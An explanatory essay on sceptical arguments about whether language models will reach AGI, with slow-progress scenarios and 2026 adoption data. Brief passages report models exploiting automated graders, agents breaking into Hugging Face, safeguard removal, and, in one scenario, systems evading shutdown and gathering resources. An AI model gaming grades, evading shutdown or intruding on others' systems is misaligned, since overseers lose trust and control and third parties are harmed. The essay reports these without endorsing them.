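In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), the University of Toronto computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy sorts arguments against language models by the kind of limit they propose. Some sceptics think that no computer could produce human-level language, or that none could do it in a reasonable time. But Guerzhoy finds that a surprisingly large number of the arguments are about learning. A big enough network can represent almost any mechanism, but training may not find the right one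 from a feasible amount of data. This kind of limit depends partly on how much data training needs, so a more efficient way of learning would raise it.

### Diminishing returns and the S-curve

Researchers describe the returns to training compute with a power law:

L = L∞ + a × C^(−α)

L is the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, and C is training compute. L∞ is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, because text is partly unpredictable. The constants a and α set the size of the rest of the error and how fast it falls as compute grows.

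Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found an α of about 0.05 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), using a version of the formula without L∞. At that value, multiplying compute by ten cuts the error by only 11% (10^−0.05 = 0.89). Halving the error requires about a million times as much compute (2^20), which would take about six years to reach if effective compute grew tenfold a year.

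Slow gains in prediction can produce fast gains in ability on long tasks, even when the returns look as poor as these. Suppose a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. Cutting the error rate per step from 2% to 1% raises the chance of success from 13% to 37%, and cutting it to 0.1% raises the chance to 90%. Genewein and colleagues note that scaling laws have predicted performance well over limited ranges, although some simple versions break down.

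A steep rise does not rule out a ceiling either. Growth toward a limit often follows an S-curve, such as

y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate, t is time and m is the midpoint. Long before the midpoint, this is almost the same as the exponential K × e^(r(t − m)). The S-curve falls below the exponential by exactly the fraction y/K, so it is 1% lower when capability is at 1% of the ceiling and 10% lower at 10%.

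Nobody could detect a gap of that size in the data on AI. METR's estimate of the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, so the estimate is about as consistent with a ceiling ten times higher as with one a thousand times higher. Genewein and colleagues think the current approach could reach its "natural" limits by the end of the decade, but that progress could also accelerate. The shape of the curve can't show which will happen, so sceptics need another reason to expect a limit.

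### Skill and the ability to learn

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher who co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge and its experience. He argues that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer with enough training data can produce high skill at almost any fixed task. General intelligence has to cope with tasks nobody prepared it for. If language models mostly recombine patterns from their training data, larger models will have more skills without being better at learning.

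AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II, learned inefficiently. According to the essay *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), it practised against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Even a professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have only 23 years of playing time, so people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster.

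One reply is that the comparison is unfair because a newborn already benefits from hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Pretraining might be closer to evolution than to childhood. If so, the speed at which a model learns something new after pretraining is what matters, and Chollet designed a series of tests to measure this.

Chollet's views have changed since he made the argument. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reprints his 2024 claim that OpenAI had set back progress toward AGI by five to ten years. In spring 2026 he said that any rapid improvement on his newest test would be real progress toward AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*.

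### Benchmarks meant to resist scaling

The first two ARC-AGI tests are puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a transformation, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games, in which the player must discover the goal as well as the rules. FrontierMath, which Epoch AI runs, consists of original mathematics problems, and its hardest tier is close to research level.

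| Benchmark | Launched | Early score | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 0% (GPT-3) | 98.5% (GPT-6 Astra, by OpenAI's count) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Below 5% | Above 90% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.37% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | About 5% | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra) |

Chollet was largely right about pretraining alone. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to about 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, although models had become far larger. A new way of training then produced a much larger gain. OpenAI's o3, which had learned to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7% in December 2024.

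Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose faster. The blogger Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and Astra reached 62.7% in early September, less than six months after the benchmark's launch.

These percentages depend on how many actions the AI takes, so they are not shares of games solved. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that, for each level, the ARC Prize Foundation divides the number of actions a human player needed by the number the AI needed and squares the result. The human player is the second-best of ten first-time players, and using fewer actions than that player earns no bonus. An AI that takes ten times as many actions scores 1%. An AI that finished every level with 26% more actions than the human would score about 63%, so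 Astra's 62.7% does not mean that it failed more than a third of the games.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two set-ups. In the standard one, where Astra scored 62.7%, a model can carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The other, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories so that the model can build on earlier work. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, and that run cost $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the standard run.

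Memory mattered more to Astra's score than extended reasoning. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning setting at "none", compared with 62.7% in the standard set-up with maximum reasoning. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the standard set-up. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7%, which is still a very large gain.

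Chollet objects to special software when people have built their own solutions into it. In one test that The Decoder describes, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with hand-made software and 0% on an unfamiliar one. This objection applies much less to the Provider Adapter, which supplies memory but no strategy for any particular game. By the standard Chollet set in the spring, Astra's score is real progress toward AGI.

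The FrontierMath scores are harder to compare over time. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems, and in June 2026 it replaced the original 50 Tier 4 problems with a corrected set of 43. OpenAI rounds Astra's result on that set to 98%. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated after Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The scores also call for some caution because OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems.

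Solving a benchmark shows that a system can do the tasks in it, and perhaps tasks that closely resemble them. Even when the test questions are secret, a developer can make thousands of similar games and train a system on those, which would make an unfamiliar kind of task familiar. A computer can also check the answers in both benchmarks, but not in the long professional assignments of GDPx, where the best score was only 12%.

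### World models and compounding errors

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who led AI research at Meta, doubts that language is the right place to start. He argues that intelligent action requires a world model, an internal model that predicts the results of an agent's actions. He thinks text contains too little information about the physical world for a system to learn one from it. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in roughly 10^14 bytes through the eyes in about 16,000 waking hours, about as much data as all the text used to train a large language model. In September 2026 the French business site Alliancy quoted him calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

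Guerzhoy classes this as another argument about learning, because a large network could represent a world model if training produced one. ARC-AGI-3 is evidence that training can produce one. ARC Prize observed Astra turning unfamiliar games into compact world models, writing the mechanics as logical rules in a shorthand it had developed itself. These games are far simpler than a kitchen or a street, so LeCun may still be right about the physical world. But developers now train models on images and the results of the models' own actions as well as on text, which weakens an argument about text alone.

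LeCun has also argued that writing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time makes errors accumulate. If each token has an independent chance e of ruining the answer, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is

(1 − e)^n

If each token independently had a 0.1% chance of introducing an error that could not be corrected, a 10,000-token answer would have less than a 0.005% chance of being correct. Reasoning models often write more than 10,000 tokens and still reach correct answers, because many errors are recoverable and models have learned to notice and fix some of them.

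Gary Marcus makes a more durable argument based on reliability. Neural networks do well on cases similar to their training data and fail unpredictably on others. Many jobs require failures to be rare, and years of building larger models have reduced confident mistakes but not eliminated them. He concludes that AGI will need to combine neural networks with symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and facts.

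Checking answers can make an unreliable system reliable. If a model solves a problem half the time, ten independent attempts will include a correct answer 99.9% of the time, and a program that recognises correct answers can pick it out. This works well in mathematics and programming but badly in law, where checking an answer can take an expert as long as writing it. This difference probably explains part of the gap between Astra's near-perfect mathematics score and the zero that every model scored in law on GDPx.

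Some evidence supports the hybrid design Marcus prefers. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), built a program without a neural network that solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle. Combined with a neural program, it scored 31.53% in a contest with strict hardware limits, better than either program alone. GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 90% with far more computing power, so a hybrid may be cheaper without being necessary.

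Marcus argued in 2025 that models which write and run code had already vindicated the hybrid approach. If he is right, today's leading systems are hybrids, and the limits of pure neural networks are weak evidence of how far those systems will get.

### Why forecasts have been too optimistic

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, criticises the reasoning behind confident forecasts. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she identifies four fallacies:

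- People assume that success at a narrow task is a step toward general intelligence.
- They expect machines to find the same things easy and hard as people do.
- They describe programs with words such as "understand", then take the words literally. Drew McDermott had complained about such "wishful mnemonics" in 1976, eight years before he warned of an AI winter.
- They assume that intelligence is separable from the body.

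Mitchell's argument weakens the case for optimism but doesn't show that present methods will stop short of general intelligence. Her warning that success on narrow tasks may not be progress toward general intelligence has less force now that one model can write software, prove theorems and summarise contracts. Her warning that things people find easy can be hard for machines has held up well, since machines produced research mathematics before they could reliably tidy an unfamiliar kitchen.

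She has also tested whether correct answers reflect the reasoning people expect. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Claas Beger, Mitchell and colleagues gave models simple puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI and asked them to state the rule they had used. Some models matched human accuracy on text versions of the puzzles, but the models' rules relied more often than people's on superficial features that happened to fit the examples. Such rules can produce correct answers on a test but fail on slightly different problems.

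### The need for new ideas

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, helped to create the methods he now considers insufficient. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the field had moved from an age of scaling, from about 2020 to 2025, back to an age of research. He argued that data for pretraining is finite, and that models score very well on tests yet make elementary mistakes in practice. A coding model might fix one bug by introducing another, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. He concluded that models generalise much worse than people and that more scale alone would not fix this. He expected a system that learns as well as a person within 5 to 20 years.

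Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, had told Patel a month earlier that AGI was about a decade away. He said that AI agents could not yet remember what people taught them or use a computer well enough to replace an employee. He had led the self-driving programme at Tesla, where each extra "nine" of reliability, such as the step from 99% to 99.9%, took about as much work as the last. He also thought reinforcement learning was wasteful, because it rewards every step of a successful attempt, including the mistaken ones.

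Both men still expected AGI to arrive. Karpathy's estimate points to the mid-2030s, which is barely slow compared with the developers' own targets, and Sutskever's range runs from 2030 to 2045. In January 2026, after both had given these estimates, Karpathy reported that the share of his code written by AI agents had risen from about 20% to about 80% within weeks.

If AGI needs new ideas, the delay depends on how fast researchers find them. Training models to reason at length was a new idea in 2024, and it spread through the industry within months. Other ideas have taken much longer to produce strong results. Backpropagation, for example, took from 1986 to 2012. AI systems that help with research should speed up the search, but nobody knows how many ideas are missing.

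### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

The most ambitious argument is mathematical. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say they have proved that creating human-like AI by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the resources needed grow so fast with the size of the problem that large cases are hopeless to solve in practice.

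They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, with perfect data and any learning method that anyone could ever invent. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, and each pairs a situation s with something a person might do in it. She has to find a program A, no larger than some limit K, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of human-like behaviours in situation s. The fraction is therefore the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random. ε(n) is a small margin, and n is the length of the description of the situation. As n grows, the margin may shrink, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. The engineer need only succeed with a probability that meets the same condition. This is a very low standard, which makes the claimed result strong.

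The proof uses another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. The task is to determine, for a given source of examples, whether a small, fast program predicts every example correctly or no program of that size does noticeably better than guessing. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this problem is intractable, given standard assumptions about computation.

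Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could feed it the examples from a Perfect-vs-Chance problem as if they were human situations and behaviours, then test the resulting program on new examples. If the program beat guessing, a perfect program would have to exist, and if repeated attempts failed, a perfect program would almost certainly not exist. This would solve an intractable problem quickly, which is a contradiction, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method exists.

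Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out the error that D describes human behaviour at the start of the argument but can be any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently in the proof. A method that learns from human data does not have to work on examples designed to be impossible to learn, such as the output of a cryptographic code. The proof therefore shows only that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists had known for decades.

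He illustrates this best by replacing "human behaviour" with "image labels" throughout the proof. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that machines cannot learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, the contest that AlexNet won in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

Human behaviour, like photographs, has a lot of structure. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow a grammar. A learning method can have a built-in preference for the right kind of pattern, as the networks that succeeded on ImageNet did. To repair the proof, van Rooij and colleagues would have to define human-like behaviour precisely and show that this distribution is hard to learn. Guerzhoy does not claim that learning it is easy, and he agrees that nobody has proved AGI inevitable.

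In his 2026 paper he adds an argument from evolution. If the physical world produced people, and producing people is computationally intractable, then either a widely believed assumption of computer science is false or humanity exists through extraordinary luck. The argument is a good reason to doubt that creating human-level intelligence is intractable by every method. It doesn't show that a company can create it from records of human behaviour, because evolution had billions of years and a different source of feedback.

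van Rooij and Guest have not given up the claim. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they write that the sun will die before machine learning produces AGI. Since the proof does not apply to human data in particular, it gives no support for that prediction.

### Four capacities that may be missing

Sceptics with different theories often name the same missing abilities, most often learning after deployment. People get better at a job by doing it, but a model's connections are normally fixed once training ends. Developers partly make up for this with notes and stored conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) found that keeping Sol's reasoning and condensing its history let it solve all six levels of one game. No leading model on the official leaderboard had solved more than the first level of that game.

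These are large gains in memory during a task, but weaker evidence that a model could build up a year of experience, since reading notes about a craft is different from having practised it. In *Nested Learning* (2025), Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google proposed networks in which some parts keep changing while others stay stable, but they tested the idea on models much smaller than commercial ones.

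The most striking mix of progress and failure is in learning from few examples. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) challenged researchers to build systems that could learn handwritten characters and the video game Frostbite from as little data as people need. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. In a statement that OpenAI published, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation called this "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

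Astra needed an enormous amount of training before it could learn so quickly. *The New Associationism* (2026), a paper that takes AI seriously as a model of human learning, concedes that today's systems train on vastly more data than any person encounters. A 13-year-old has heard something like 100 million words, while Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as much. This inefficiency matters little where data is plentiful, but much more for skills that leave few records, such as private negotiation or psychotherapy.

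Long-range planning has improved quickly by METR's measure, from tasks of a few minutes in 2023 to tasks of many hours in 2026. OpenAI reports that Sol finished the video game Pokémon FireRed, which requires thousands of connected decisions. In such cases the goal is clear and the system can detect its progress. The low scores on GDPx suggest that models still plan much worse when they have to decide what a good result looks like.

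Physical skill is the least advanced of the four, although the claim that AI cannot learn from video is too strong. Meta researchers trained V-JEPA 2 (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), a model based on LeCun's ideas, on more than a million hours of video and then on only 62 hours of robot data. It could direct a robot arm to pick up and place unfamiliar objects in new settings, with success rates of about 65–80%. A 20% failure rate would be intolerable in a factory. However, AGI defined by cognitive work does not require a body, so poor robots would delay it only if some kinds of thinking depend on physical experience.

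### Predictions that failed and predictions that stand

In November 2025, *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* claimed that no language model had ever produced a correct and novel idea in any scientific, technical, medical or academic field. It doubted that even a million times more data and compute would change this.

Reported proofs contradicted the claim within a year. OpenAI says that Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines. Genewein and colleagues also list a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be. Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Zvi reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer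 checks every step, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Some recent claims may not survive scrutiny, though it is very unlikely that all of them will fail.

The essay's claims about cost have not failed in the same way. It cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that scaling up reinforcement learning by as much again would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose in 2026 without anything close to that much electricity, so that progress evidently did not depend on repeating the increase. But Ord's calculation could still be right about what further progress would take if researchers run out of better ideas.

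Sceptics' predictions about reliability and data have held up best. In late 2026, models still needed far more training data than people do, and failed most long assignments whose results a computer could not check. These shortcomings are good reasons to expect some kinds of work to take much longer to automate than mathematics did, but they are weak evidence of a permanent limit, because sceptics had also said that present methods could not solve unfamiliar puzzles or produce original proofs, and models later did both.

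The essay put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well below one in a thousand. Such an estimate would require near certainty that no one will solve the remaining problems in six years. One of its main reasons, that no language model had produced a new idea, was out of date within months.

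## What published slow scenarios say the coming years would look like

If present methods stop short of AGI, what happens next will depend on how capable AI already is, how widely people use it and whether investors keep funding it. Several research groups and public bodies have written detailed scenarios of how those years might look.

Four publications include slow scenarios for AI, none of which is a forecast. An OECD working paper by Hobbs and colleagues describes two slow routes to 2030, "Progress Stalls" and "Progress Slows". *The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, includes a scenario called "Plateau" with two endings. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) includes "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier". The oldest scenario is "AI-Fizzle", which the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak sketched in *Five Worlds of AI*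 in April 2023.

| Scenario | Why progress slows | AI at the end | Investment | Economic effect | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Technical limits or a collapse in investment | Much as in 2025 | May fall sharply or stay high | No estimate | Mid-2030 |
| Progress Slows | Diminishing returns, bottlenecks in power and data | An assistant for tasks of hours to days | Weakens as returns fall | No estimate | Mid-2030 |
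| Plateau: "A bright winter" | Too little good data, agents that do not generalise | Useful tools for particular jobs | Collapses in 2027, cautiously returns in 2028 | Gradual gains, failed start-ups | 2029 |
| Plateau: "Decentralised mayhem" | The same, until a breakthrough in 2027 | Strong agents that anyone can run | Revives in 2027 | Billions in damage from cyberattacks | Mid-2029 |
| Slow Burn | Limits on compute, data and model design after 2028 | Better than experts at code, weak at open-ended work | Market correction in 2028 | Minimal growth | 2030 |
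| Open Frontier | Conflict disrupts chip supplies after 2028 | The same as in Slow Burn | Market correction in 2028 | Modest growth, considerable layoffs | 2030 |
| AI-Fizzle | The cost of reliability, or politics | Too costly or unreliable for most jobs | No detail | Smaller than the computer revolution | No date |

### The OECD's stall and slowdown

The OECD scores AI on nine capabilities, each from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 3 for language, creativity, vision, and knowledge and memory. They scored 2 for social interaction, problem solving, metacognition (judging one's own reasoning), physical manipulation, and robotic intelligence.

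In Progress Stalls, all nine scores are unchanged in 2030. In Progress Slows, language rises to 4, while social interaction, problem solving and metacognition rise to 3. No score reaches 5 in either scenario, so neither includes AGI by 2030.

Hobbs and colleagues also estimate how long a task AI could complete half the time in each scenario. They started from METR's figures for seven kinds of task. For the stall, they simply doubled each figure. For the slowdown, they let the lengths keep doubling but made each doubling take 30% longer than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is then

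T = d × (1.3^n − 1) / 0.3

where d is the time the first doubling takes. For software, the trend at the start was one doubling every seven months. That leaves room for between four and five doublings from October 2025 to mid-2030, compared with eight at a constant pace.

| Kind of task | Starting length | Progress Stalls, mid-2030 | Progress Slows, mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 12 hours | 1 day | Over a month |
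| Mathematics problems | 2 hours | 3 hours | 17 days |
| Software engineering | 2.3 hours | 4 hours | 2 days |
| Driving without human intervention | 1.6 hours | 3 hours | 10 hours |
| Using a computer | 1.8 minutes | 3 minutes | 3 hours |
| Navigating websites | 2.5 minutes | 4 minutes | 1 hour |
| Controlling a simulated robot arm | 1.8 minutes | 3 minutes | 1 hour |

A day here means 24 hours of human work, so two days of software engineering is more than a normal working week. The fields diverge because they started with different doubling times, 2.5 months for science questions and 20 months for driving. The science figure comes from a multiple-choice test, so it doesn't mean AI could run a month-long experiment.

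Hobbs and colleagues compare the stall in AI progress to the speed of airliners, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots because drag increases steeply near the speed of sound. Concorde later carried passengers at twice the speed of sound for 27 years, so the limit was partly cost. Air travel kept growing long after aircraft stopped getting faster.

They compare the slowdown to antibiotic discovery. Researchers discovered many antibiotics from the 1940s to the 1960s, then fewer as they used up what existing methods could easily find. This seems closer to AI's situation. Nobody has identified a physical barrier that would stop AI at a particular level, but any research method can run out of easy discoveries.

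Hobbs and colleagues also give a good reason to doubt that progress will stall completely. Past rates of innovation make it likely that researchers will find some better algorithms by 2030, and even disappointing returns to scale would bring small gains.

### Calm and disruptive versions of the same slowdown

Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 out of 5 for capability on the Government Office for Science's scale, where a 1 still means AI substantially more capable than in 2026. In both scenarios, AI writes nearly all code by 2030 and does well-defined tasks about as well as a competent assistant, but it struggles to produce new insights, finish open-ended work or retain skills it learns after deployment.

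The two scenarios differ mainly because of price and access. In Slow Burn, worries about reliability, legal liability and public opposition keep companies from giving AI much autonomy. Growth barely rises, job losses fall mostly on junior staff, and cyber defences generally keep up with attacks. The market correction destroys many start-ups and slows the British economy without causing a recession.

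In Open Frontier, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, nearly match the best closed ones. Businesses adapt them cheaply and become more productive, and some lay off middle managers as well as junior staff. Criminals, who can also remove the models' safeguards cheaply, automate hacking campaigns that last for weeks. Operators occasionally lose control of systems, which then gather resources and evade shutdown.

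That last outcome is compatible with slow progress. OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face in July 2026, using models that would rank below the scenario's 2030 models.

Plateau is divided similarly. Until early 2027 it follows a single story, in which developers run short of good data and AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them. A fictional company, FrontierAI, then bets on a training run with five times as much compute as any public model has used.

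In "A bright winter", the run brings only modest gains. AI shares plunge and many start-ups close, but people keep using coding assistants, research tools and digital companions, and cheap open models keep prices low. Investors cautiously return during 2028. This might not count as an AI winter by the definition used here, because funding recovers within about a year and the public never loses interest.

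In "Decentralised mayhem", the training run succeeds. Four months later, a rival releases an open-weight model of similar ability, with protections against malicious retraining. A research collective breaks the protections in December 2027, and attackers use the uncensored versions against small companies and local governments. The United States, the EU and China then ban the open publication of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. This ending hardly describes a plateau, since it begins with a breakthrough. Open Frontier is more troubling because the damage there requires no breakthrough.

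In Aaronson and Barak's AI-Fizzle scenario, AI's effects are limited "for both good and bad", and regulation is "not terribly important". They compare AI to nuclear power, which excited people at first but never fulfilled most of its promise. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, argues instead that existing AI is enough to transform work and culture as it spreads. The attacks of 2026 support its view about harm, but they don't show how large the economic effects will be.

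Part of the disagreement is about what a fizzle is. LessWrong's *AI-Fizzle* defines it by outcome, as a future in which transformative AI never arrives and AI affects civilisation less than the industrial or computer revolution did. A reader commenting on *Five Worlds of AI by Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak* complains that sorting futures by outcome gives little insight. The complaint is fair here because AI could have a small effect either because it stays weak or because it becomes strong but few organisations use it, and a government would need very different policies for each.

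### How the dates have held up

In Plateau, capabilities level off by late 2026, and money for large data centres becomes harder to find before then. Neither happened. METR's evidence from Anthropic pointed to faster progress, and the biggest companies' capital spending reached a record in the third quarter. Share prices plunged in November, about eight months earlier than in the scenario, but not because a training run had failed.

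Several of the think tank's smaller predictions came true. Coding agents became routine in software teams by mid-2026. Models exploited flaws in automated grading, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests. Progress was also much faster on tasks where a computer could check the answers.

The mechanism in Plateau could therefore still operate later. If developers ran out of useful data in 2028 instead of 2026, the story would still be coherent, but AI would stop improving at a much higher level, with far more ability to replace workers and attack computer systems. "A bright winter" would be harder to believe, because its calm depends on progress stopping before AI could do much damage.

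AI exceeded the OECD's stall scenario almost immediately. The scenario had AI handling software tasks of about four hours in 2030, but in February 2026, the month the working paper came out, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval starting at five hours. Under the rule for the Progress Slows scenario, AI would not have reached 16 hours before autumn 2027, yet METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview was at least that in early 2026.

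A stall could still begin now. Applying the OECD's doubling rule to the 30- to 40-hour estimates for the best models of November 2026 would put the ceiling at 60 to 80 hours. AI would then be better at software in 2030 than in the OECD's Progress Slows scenario. The hour estimates are uncertain. Software has also improved unusually fast, so the OECD's low scores for robotics and physical manipulation may prove much closer to the truth.

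The British scenarios, from June 2026, place the slowdown after 2028, so nobody can test that yet. They also place the market correction in 2028, but AI shares crashed in 2026, though another correction could still follow. The expectation that AI will still be poor at new insights in 2030 also looks doubtful after the mathematical proofs of 2026, although mathematics is unusually easy to check.

Aaronson and Barak give no dates for their AI-Fizzle scenario. They wrote only that AI would run out of steam "fairly soon", at a time when the best model had a time horizon of about four minutes. On any ordinary reading of "fairly soon", they were wrong about capabilities. Their economic argument has held up better. They suggest that the cost of each gain in reliability could rise so fast that people remain cheaper for most jobs.

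The main objection is that prices are falling. At the rate Genewein and colleagues estimate, a job that costs a hundred times too much becomes affordable in a little over three years. But lower prices help only with work that AI can already do reliably at some price. Models that fail most long professional assignments may need better methods as well as lower prices.

### AI as a normal technology

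All these scenarios concern progress in what AI can do. Slow adoption is a separate possibility, and its best-known advocates are two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can control and that its effects will arrive over decades. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples.

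"AI as Normal Technology" presents the idea that AI is a normal technology as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat AI. A reader can accept one of these without the others, since AI could be an ordinary tool today and stop being one in ten years.

Their argument about speed separates several stages. Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* give an example of each:

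- Invention produces new methods and capabilities, such as large language models.
- Innovation turns them into products, such as an AI code editor.
- Early adoption follows, as when individuals use AI to make simple apps.
- Adaptation comes last, when people change how they live and work to suit the technology. Narayanan's example is extreme personalisation.

Benchmarks measure the first stage, but most economic benefits depend on the last. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model still has to test it on its own patients, settle who is liable for mistakes and retrain staff, and a better model speeds up only some of this work.

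The main historical example in these scenarios is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors did little to raise factory productivity. Owners had replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor and left everything else where it was. Productivity rose when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

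One objection is that AI spreads much faster than electricity did, because people already own the phones and computers it runs on. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that counting users exaggerates the change. They cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but used it for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

AI may also do some of the work needed to adopt it. An agent can write the software that connects it to a company's records, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. But an agent cannot accept legal liability or give itself permission to see those records, so its help should shorten the delay more in a software company than in a hospital.

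The blogger oliviahelens argues in *AI is not normal technology* that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, it does not follow that AI is like past technologies. She concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. Her concern is whether AI will eventually change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did, and slow adoption is no evidence against that.

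The most important objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, when applied to the arrival of AGI, is that AI developers can use their own systems before anyone else does. Anthropic could have Claude write most of its code while most companies had not adopted AI at all. Slow adoption elsewhere would delay AGI only if it left developers with too little revenue to pay for the computing power they need. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about the economy for another decade and still be wrong about how fast capabilities improve.

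According to a review in the legal journal Jotwell, their case for restraint in AI policy does not extend to laws against the harms of existing AI, such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

### How far adoption had gone in 2026

The most useful American data come from a government survey that represents all employers outside farming. The U.S. Census Bureau publishes new figures from it every two weeks (*Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2026). From December 2025 to early May 2026, between 17% and 20% of firms used AI, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Between 20% and 23% expected to use it within six months.

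Older figures from the survey are not comparable with newer ones. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", but it now asks about AI used in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A chart that joins the two series will show a jump partly caused by the new wording.

*Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that, counting only answers to the new question, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, six percentage points a year, it would take almost ten more years to reach 80%. New technologies often spread faster in the middle of their adoption than at the start, so it may take less time.

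The result also depends on what the survey counts. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of firms, accounting for 32% of employment, used AI between November and January. *AI adoption by firm size* (Poleg) shows that by August, use ranged from about a fifth of the smallest firms to more than a third of the largest. Surveys of individuals give higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% used generative AI for work in November 2025, some of them presumably without their employers' involvement.

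McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, which relies on companies' own reports, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. None of these figures measures how much AI helps, and the costs may come before the benefits, as they did with electricity.

Large gains should be easiest to find in programming. Hobbs and colleagues cite randomised trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company in which developers with coding assistants completed 26% more tasks. But completing more tasks doesn't necessarily produce more useful software, and two studies examined later stages of the process.

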